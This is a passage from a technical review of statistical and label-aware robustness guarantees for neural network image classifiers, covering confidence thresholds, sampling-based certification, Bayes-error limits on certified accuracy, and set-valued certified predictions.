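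The net limits how often an input is both confident and unstable. This limit is of little use for a threshold that hardly any input reaches, since every input above it could be unstable. The user therefore chooses $p_{\min}$, the smallest share of inputs that must reach $\tau$, and the guarantee is then that at most a fraction $\eta=\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ of the confident inputs are unstable. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, this is 1 percent. The same sample must confirm that enough inputs reach $\tau$, and the remaining $\delta/2$ covers the chance that it does so wrongly. In a sample of 989,534 images, at least 13,118 (about 1.3 percent) must have a confidence of $\tau$ or more. At a lower threshold that half of all inputs reach, the same sample limits unstable inputs to 0.02 percent of the confident ones.

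### Reading a radius from the confidence

For each confidence level, Blohm and colleagues record the smallest radius of any sampled input with at least that confidence. These radii form a step function that never decreases as confidence rises. A user can then run the network on a new input and use its confidence to look up a radius, without testing that input's robustness.

The chance that a new input's true radius is below the staircase is less than $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps. The staircases in the experiments had between 3 and 60 steps. With 60 steps and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the staircase assigns too large a radius to at most 0.6 percent of inputs.

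This limit can be too large to be informative. In the example classifier, the radius rises steadily with confidence, so almost every sampled input adds its own step, and a million steps make the limit far larger than 1. Blohm and colleagues suggest rounding the radii down. In the example, rounding to tenths leaves about 50 steps and lowers the limit to 0.5 percent.

### Results in 230 runs

They trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half with standard training and half with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. For auto_LiRPA, they relaxed the settings to $\varepsilon=0.0025$ and $p_{\min}=0.05$, which requires 31,635 images and limits failures to 5 percent. They then checked the results on 10,000 test images. A run counts as consistent if the failure rate on the test images stays within the guaranteed limit at every threshold and few enough of the images fall below the staircase.

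| Network (parameters) | Training | Local test | Consistent runs | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small (39,000) | standard | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, small | adversarial | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional (1.7 million) | standard | auto_LiRPA | 15 of 15 | 245 |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | auto_LiRPA | 13 of 15 | 246 |
| MNIST, small | standard | PGD | 25 of 25 | 0.2 |
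| MNIST, small | adversarial | PGD | 19 of 25 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 (272,000) | standard | PGD | 17 of 25 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | adversarial | PGD | 25 of 25 | 133 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 (9.5 million) | standard | PGD | 25 of 25 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | adversarial | PGD | 22 of 25 | 308 |

These networks are far larger than TwoSafe or VHAGaR can handle. However, VGG11 was tested only with PGD, so the largest network with a proof around each sampled image has 1.7 million parameters.

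In 19 runs (8 percent), the test images did not fit the guarantee, although $\delta$ was 1 percent. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the failures on the small MNIST network to one split of the data and see a similar pattern for ResNet20. They set these cases aside, count 5 failures in the remaining 180 runs (2.8 percent) and call this close to $\delta$, which is rather generous. Users have to worry about a poor match between sampled and new images, so the excluded runs seem the most useful. However, a few images can decide whether a run counts as consistent. For the standard ResNet20, the limit allowed about 3 test images below the staircase, and the worst run had 8.

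According to the paper's abstract, the method describes robustness better than the best sampling-based approaches. The experiments don't show this directly, because they compare training methods and local tests but include no earlier sampling method as a baseline.

### Random neighbours instead of the worst one

Earlier statistical methods sampled both inputs and their neighbours at random, which gives much lower failure rates. In the example classifier, 8 percent of inputs have a neighbour within 0.4 with the other label, but a randomly chosen input and neighbour have different labels only 2 percent of the time.

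In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) defend the use of random neighbours for systems such as aircraft, which they expect to encounter scratched lenses and transmission errors more often than attackers. Regulators already accept jet engines on the basis of a low failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that Levy and Katz regard RoMA strictly as a safety tool, with parallels to aviation standards.

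RoMA runs the network on a few hundred random neighbours of one input and records the highest confidence given to any wrong class for each neighbour. It fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often they would exceed a threshold. For one CIFAR-10 image, the values averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, which puts about 96 percent of neighbours below a threshold of 0.6. The values were normally distributed for fewer than 13 percent of the test images, so RoMA usually has to transform them first. If the transformed values still fail a test for normality, RoMA gives no result.

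A test on a few hundred values can't rule out a different shape in the far tail, where the rare failures are, although Levy and Katz say that this test guarantees sound results. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) reports that RoMA came within 1 percent of exact counts on networks small enough to allow them. This is reassuring about common failures, but an error of that size could hide failures much rarer than 1 percent.

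Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend the method from one input to a whole class. For class $i$, they define the score

$$\Pr\bigl(|s_i(x)-s_i(x')|<t\bigr)$$

where $x$ is a random example of the class and $x'$ is a random neighbour within $r$. This is the global score tolerance with "for all pairs" replaced by "for most random pairs". It does not say how often labels change. With softmax probabilities and $t=0.1$, the example classifier scores 100 percent, although 8 percent of its inputs can change label.

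They tested a DenseNet with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class, with $r=0.04$ and $t=0.07$. The scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes, and each class took less than 21 minutes. It is not quite clear what these numbers measure, because the published algorithm passes $t$ to RoMA, which uses it as a confidence threshold for wrong classes, not as a limit on how far a score moves.

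Levy and colleagues conclude that airplanes are significantly more robust than other classes, but their airplane photographs all show one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data. A wider choice of airplanes might have scored lower. Levy and colleagues also allow an error of 5 percentage points, while the best and worst classes differ by only 0.39. They derive the 5-point error from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounds on the individual results, by assuming that these lie within five standard deviations. If we assume only that each result lies between 0 and 1, the inequality gives no guarantee that 100 images keep the error within 5 points.

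Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to the worst case. They choose a share $q$ of random neighbours that may have a different label, and calculate how many inputs stay within it:

$$R(q)=\Pr\bigl(\text{at most a share } q \text{ of the neighbours of } X \text{ within } r \text{ get another label}\bigr)$$

Plotting $R(q)$ against $q$ gives one cumulative robustness curve per radius. In the example with $r=0.4$, the curve is a straight line from 92 percent at $q=0$ to 100 percent at $q=0.5$. The value at $q=0$ is the worst-case result, since no neighbour may then change the label.

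Ordinary sampling cannot measure a very small $q$. Li and colleagues therefore use multilevel splitting, which repeatedly keeps the 10% of neighbours closest to a label change and generates new ones from them. If it takes ten rounds to reach a label change, the probability is about $0.1^{10}$. The method is slow, so they run it on a few dozen inputs and use regression to estimate the result for the others.

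The network used by Li and colleagues recognises handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. About 95 percent of inputs stayed within $q=10^{-5}$, but only 86 percent stayed within $10^{-10}$ and 74 percent within $10^{-15}$. So roughly a quarter of the inputs have neighbours with a different label that random noise would practically never hit. An attacker can search for those neighbours, so the 95 percent figure would be a poor guide to security. Li and colleagues, unlike Blohm and colleagues, do not take confidence into account, so borderline inputs also count as failures.

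### When the inputs come from somewhere else

These guarantees hold only for the distribution the samples came from. If inputs to the example classifier were spread between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −5 and 5, the share of failures at $\tau=0.55$ would rise from 4.2 to 67 percent for the same classifier. The exact rule at $\tau=0.6$ would still hold.

Blohm and colleagues calculate how much a change in the data weakens their guarantee. Let $\Lambda$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The limit on failures becomes

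$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}$$

With their PGD settings, $\Lambda=0.001$ raises the limit from 1 to 12 percent, and $\Lambda=0.005$ raises it above 100 percent. The limit is much less sensitive to $\Lambda$ when more inputs reach the threshold. If half of all inputs reach it, $\Lambda=0.001$ gives a limit of only 0.22 percent.

Their own samples are not fresh images either. They added random noise to the fifth of the training data that each network had not seen, so a million samples are noisy copies of 10,000 or 12,000 images. Noise spoils the perfectly black background of a clean digit, so $\Lambda$ is probably close to 1 if measured on the images. The proof depends on the difference in radius and confidence, which may be far smaller, but they do not measure it. The test results are therefore better evidence about new images than the theorem is.

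A user who retrains the network on the failures also needs a new sample. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which uses similar statistics to check neural network compilers, warns that if a distribution is chosen from earlier observations, the guarantee holds only with new samples from that distribution.

The guarantee of Blohm and colleagues covers an attacker who receives a random input and alters it by less than $r$, as long as the original was confident, because the local test looks for the worst change. It does not cover an attacker who can choose the original, since they can look for the rare inputs that fail. It also does not cover an attacker who starts from an unconfident input and alters it to get a confident wrong answer. The exact asymmetric rule forbids this, but such altered inputs may almost never appear in a random sample, so a user who looks up the confidence of one on the staircase could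 get a radius that is far too large.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) instead state their guarantee for the altered input. A quick check decides whether to approve each answer. The probability, over random originals, that the check approves an answer changed by an attacker is at most $\alpha$, however the attacker alters each original within $r$. To set the check, they need a sample of unaltered inputs like those the system will receive, and they use the known effect of random noise to allow for the attack.

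On ImageNet with $r=0.14$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the check certified 56 percent of images with 51 runs of the network per image, while randomized smoothing certified 70 percent with 2,000 runs. Here $\alpha$ is a share of all inputs, including those the check rejects. If the check approves 56 percent of inputs, the guarantee would still allow an attacker to change about 9 percent of the approved answers.

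## Ambiguous images: judging label changes against human labels

A confidence threshold identifies borderline inputs using the classifier's own scores, which can be wrong just as its labels can. The alternative is to use human judgments and count a label change as a fault only if nobody could reasonably defend the new label.

### Counterexamples that a person would accept

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary check of local robustness. A verifier looks within $r$ of an image for a second image $x'$ that the network labels differently. An expert then lists every label that seems reasonable for $x'$. Call this list $O(x')$. The counterexample is

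$$\text{a true positive if }\mathrm{label}(x')\notin O(x'),\qquad \text{a false positive if }\mathrm{label}(x')\in O(x')$$

In one example, the network labels a handwritten digit as 2 and a nearby image as 1. The nearby image does look like a 1, so counting this label change as a fault would be a false positive. In another example, the label changes from 1 to 3 although the altered image still looks like a 1, so the change is a real fault.

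The test resembles the error-region definition, except that an image may have several true labels. It also catches fewer errors, because the expert sees only images whose predicted label changed. For example, if the network still classifies an image as a 2 when it now looks only like a 1, the verifier does not report it.

Afzal and colleagues ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three networks for digits (MNIST) and three for photographs (CIFAR-10), using 1,000 images from each dataset. It found 3,320 counterexamples for the digits and 2,231 for the photographs. That was too many for people to judge, so they used a panel of other networks instead of a human expert. A label counted as reasonable if at least three of nine networks assigned it to a digit, or at least four of 13 to a photograph.

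The panel excused 190 of the digits (5.7 percent) and 75 of the photographs (3.4 percent). The paper gives 6.9 and 1.95 percent, but those rates match only one combination of network and radius per dataset. People also checked the panel's verdicts for these two combinations.

| Verdict | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| excused by panel and people | 35 | 8 |
| excused by the panel only | 13 | 4 |
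| excused by people only | 44 | 27 |
| real fault for both | 603 | 576 |
| all counterexamples | 695 | 615 |

People excused 79 digits (11.4 percent) and 35 photographs (5.7 percent). The paper gives 12.86 percent for the digits, which does not match its counts. The panel missed more than half of the excusable cases, so it is a poor substitute for people.

Afzal and colleagues correctly conclude that local robustness can be overly conservative, but about nine in ten of the digit counterexamples, and a larger share of the photographic ones, were real faults by human judgement.

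### Fixing the allowed labels before the search

A verifier cannot stop to ask a person about each image it considers. Afzal and colleagues therefore collect the labels for the original image first. If $E(x)$ is the panel's list for $x$, the rule is

$$\forall x':\ \|x-x'\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x')\in E(x)$$

The list stays fixed during the search, so the verifier only has to look for an image where some class outside the list scores higher than every class on it. For one digit that the panel read as a 1 or a 7, the ordinary search had stopped at a neighbour labelled 1, while the new search found one labelled 8.

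On the digit network that people had checked, the new rule reduced the number of counterexamples only from 695 to 682. People judged 22 of these harmless, down from 79, so the number of harmful ones rose from 616 to 660. Many images with a harmless counterexample evidently had a harmful one nearby. Finding a harmless counterexample therefore does not show that the image is robust, and the verifier has to keep searching.

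### How overlapping classes limit robust accuracy

Some inputs have no single correct label. People disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images in a relabelling project called CIFAR-10H, which Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, cite as evidence of this. On such data, even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong. Its error rate is the Bayes error:

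$$\beta=\mathrm{E}\bigl[\,1-\max_k \Pr(\text{class } k\mid X)\,\bigr]$$

Zhang and Sun argue that class overlap also limits certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs with a correct and provably stable label. To see why, suppose one-dimensional inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the probability that the true class is A rises linearly from 0 at −0.6 to 1 at 0.6. No classifier is more accurate than one that always picks the likelier class. That classifier is wrong an average of a quarter of the time between −0.6 and 0.6, where 20 percent of inputs lie, and is always right elsewhere. Its overall error rate, the Bayes error, is therefore 5 percent.

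Now require a stable label for $r=0.4$. The classifier fails at every input within 0.4 of the boundary, even where its label is right. Between 0.4 and 0.6 from the boundary, its label is stable but still wrong one time in twelve on average. The total error is

$$\frac{0.8}{6}+\frac{0.4}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{12}\approx 0.139$$

This leaves a robust accuracy of 86.1 percent, the highest any classifier can reach. Robust inputs with different labels must lie more than $2r$ apart, so a classifier that uses both labels must have a strip at least 0.8 wide where inputs are not robust. The strip reduces robust accuracy least around 0, where even the better label is often wrong. A classifier that always answers A has no such strip but is right only half the time. A refusal label does not help either, because this measure counts refusals as failures.

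Most of the loss comes from the two classes lying next to each other, and little of it comes from ambiguity. Even if the true classes switched sharply at 0, making the Bayes error zero, the limit would rise only to 86.7 percent.

Dohmatob (2019) and Pydi and Jog (2020) showed that, for two classes, the lowest achievable robust error rises as the class distributions move closer together, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

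### The limits computed for real datasets

To get a number for any dataset, Zhang and Sun first blur the data by spreading each example evenly over its neighbourhood. They count every input near the boundary of the blurred classes as a failure, then add the Bayes error of the blurred data everywhere else. Moons, in the first row, is a synthetic dataset with two crescent-shaped classes.

| Data | $r$ (per feature or pixel) | Computed limit | Certified in their tests |
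|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | about 75% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% |

The best published result Zhang and Sun cite for CIFAR-10 is 62.84 percent, from 2023. Their project page still gives 67.49 percent as the limit, without a correction.

However, the blurring step seems to make the limit too low. In the one-dimensional case above, the limit is 85.4 percent, but the example classifier reaches 86.1 percent. When a robust input is more than $r$ from the boundary, only the uncertainty of its own label can make the answer wrong, but the formula also adds uncertainty from its neighbours. The problem is clearer if the classifier receives only inputs with $|x|\ge 0.5$, spread evenly up to 3, and the true classes switch at 0. With $r=0.4$, every answer is correct and stable, but the formula allows at most 99 percent.

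The figures for images are also estimates, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun approximate it by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each example and adds up the bumps. This method is unreliable for images with 3,072 colour values, so the 67.49 percent is best read as a rough estimate of how hard the task is.

No certified result in these published comparisons exceeds the limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists certified accuracies of 62.6 and 62.7 percent at the same radius. Its network, BRONet, classifies 68.8 percent of images correctly under attack. That does not refute the limit, because accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out.

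Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter requirement, that the classifier give the true label to every neighbour too. No input with an uncertain class, or close to an input with one, can then count as robust. In the one-dimensional case, this excludes everything within 1.0 of the boundary and lowers the limit to 66.7 percent. On Moons, their measured result fell from 84.24 percent to almost zero. They suggest that the robustness requirement may need rethinking.

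One way to relax the robustness requirement is to let a small share of neighbours change label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proves that the upper limit on robust accuracy rises with the share allowed. If a tenth of the neighbours may differ, the example classifier's robust accuracy rises from 86.1 to 88.2 percent, which is also its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.32 with no exceptions.

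### Leaving out regions where a boundary is expected

Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, use existing human labels. Their tool, MuL2, starts with many correctly classified inputs and draws a ball of radius $r$ around each. A boundary has to pass somewhere between two differently labelled inputs, so the tool ignores label changes where their balls overlap.

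Suppose the known inputs for the example classifier are 0.3, labelled A, and −0.2, labelled B. With $r=0.4$, their neighbourhoods overlap from −0.1 to 0.2, so a switch to B at −0.1 is not a fault. If the classifier's boundary were at 0.25 instead, inputs such as 0.22 would also switch to B, which would be a fault because 0.22 lies outside the overlap.

MuL2 needs only the network's answers, not its weights. It picks random points on the surface of each ball, since almost all the volume of a ball with hundreds of dimensions lies near its surface. It is quicker to run the network first and check for an overlap only if the label has changed. On three networks, with 1,000 known inputs and 20 minutes each, the results were:

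| Network | Label changes found | In an overlap | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 (digits) | 15,573 | 279 | 1.8% |
| LeNet5 (digits) | 12,098 | 342 | 2.8% |
| ResNet20 (photographs) | 5,158 | 184 | 3.6% |

These shares are weak evidence of how common ambiguity is. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random change hardly ever moves an image towards one particular other image, so random points rarely land in an overlap. An attack that moves a 4 towards a 9 would land there much more often.

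The exclusion is also rather crude. It misses an expected boundary if no known inputs lie near both sides of it. And it allows any label in the overlap between a 4 and a 9, so the network could answer 0 there without it counting as a fault. A list of allowed labels would catch that error.

### Accepting any label from a set

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) build such lists into GloRo Nets. Let $F^k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ classes with the highest scores. A network is top-$k$ robust at $x$ if this set is the same for every input within distance $r$ of $x$.

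Top-$k$ robustness can fail where ordinary robustness holds. With scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, a tiny change may swap second and third place, which alters the top two but not the top class. Leino and Fredrikson therefore propose relaxed top-$k$ robustness, which requires the set of top $k$ classes to stay the same for at least one $k$ up to a chosen maximum. As written, their definition allows a different $k$ for each neighbour, but their proof establishes the stronger guarantee that a single $k$ works for the whole neighbourhood.

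To check it, the network calculates how far the classes in the set stay ahead of all the others in the worst case:

$$\mathrm{lead}_k(x)=\min_{j\in F^k(x),\ i\notin F^k(x)}\bigl\{s_j(x)-s_i(x)-K_{ji}\,r\bigr\}$$

Here $K_{ji}$ is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between two scores. The network refuses only if no allowed $k$ gives a positive lead. Suppose the scores are 5, 4.8 and 2, and each difference can change by at most 0.5 within $r$. The first class leads the second by only 0.2, which is too little to guarantee a single label, but the third class is far enough behind to guarantee that the label stays within the top two.

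In relaxed top-$k$ robustness, the network's output determines the set of classes. Affinity robustness also requires the set to fit inside one of several human-approved groups of classes. It resembles VHAGaR's targeted rule, which forbids only a switch to a named class.

Leino and Fredrikson tested both on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images covering ten types of land use, and on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups. They used a radius of 0.141.

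| Data | Allowed answers | Correct and certified | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | any set of up to three | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | one class, plus highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | one class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | any set of up to five | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | sets within one group | 32.3% | 59.9% |

The satellite images show why this can be reasonable. A picture of a road through farmland has only one official label, but "highway" and "annual crop" both describe it. The ordinary GloRo Net refused 39 percent of highway images, and the network with sets of up to three labels certified 72 percent of those refused images.

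The clearest benefit, shown in the second column of percentages, is that fewer images go unanswered. The rise in correct answers comes partly from the definition, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is anywhere in the certified set. With only two classes, as in the example classifier, allowing both would make every answer "correct" and guarantee nothing.

Leino and Fredrikson also applied affinity robustness to collision avoidance, allowing the label to switch only between neighbouring advisories, such as weak left and strong left. Their network refused 19.5 percent of inputs in a synthetic test set. Certifying an input takes one run of the network, whereas an earlier verifier needed 7.6 hours on average for each input it certified.

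Approved groups apply to classes, not to individual inputs. If highway and river share a group, the rule also permits a switch to "highway" on a photograph that plainly shows a river. "Clear of conflict" may be a fair substitute for a weak left turn when the other aircraft is far away, but not when it is close. Afzal and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate list for each image, but this requires a judgement for every image.

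### When the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place

Relaxed top-$k$ robustness shares a weakness with confidence thresholds, since both use the classifier's scores to decide which confusions are acceptable. Suppose training puts the example classifier's boundary at 1 instead of 0, so that the score of A is $x-1$. People still find inputs ambiguous only within 0.6 of 0. Moving an input from 1.1 to 0.8 now changes the label from A to B, although people would clearly label both inputs A.

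This is a real fault, but the confidences are only 0.52 and 0.55, so the symmetric confidence rule with $\tau=0.6$ does not count it as a violation. The misplaced boundary never causes a violation of that rule at $r=0.4$, because the low confidences move with the boundary. Calibration does not solve this, since a calibrated classifier can still be unsure about images that people find easy.

The opposite mistake also happens. With the boundary back at 0 and the scores multiplied by ten, a change in the original score from 0.3 to −0.1 flips the label while both confidences stay above 0.7. The symmetric rule at $\tau=0.7$ reports a violation, but people would accept either label for both inputs.

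Human judgement gets both cases right, but only for inputs that somebody has looked at. Afzal and colleagues had people check only 1,310 of their 5,551 counterexamples, and no finite set of judgements can support a proof about every input in a continuous region. Judges may also disagree. If one judge reads a digit as a 4 and another thinks it could be a 4 or a 9, a change of label from 4 to 9 is a real fault to the first and harmless to the second. Afzal and colleagues do not report how many people judged the images or how often they agreed.

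People can still check whether a score-based exemption is sensible by labelling a random sample of the inputs it exempts. At $\tau=0.55$, the original example classifier exempts inputs within about 0.2 of 0, all of which people find ambiguous. The version with the misplaced boundary exempts inputs within about 0.2 of 1, all of which people would call a clear A. A few dozen labels would distinguish the two classifiers, which the symmetric rule treats alike.
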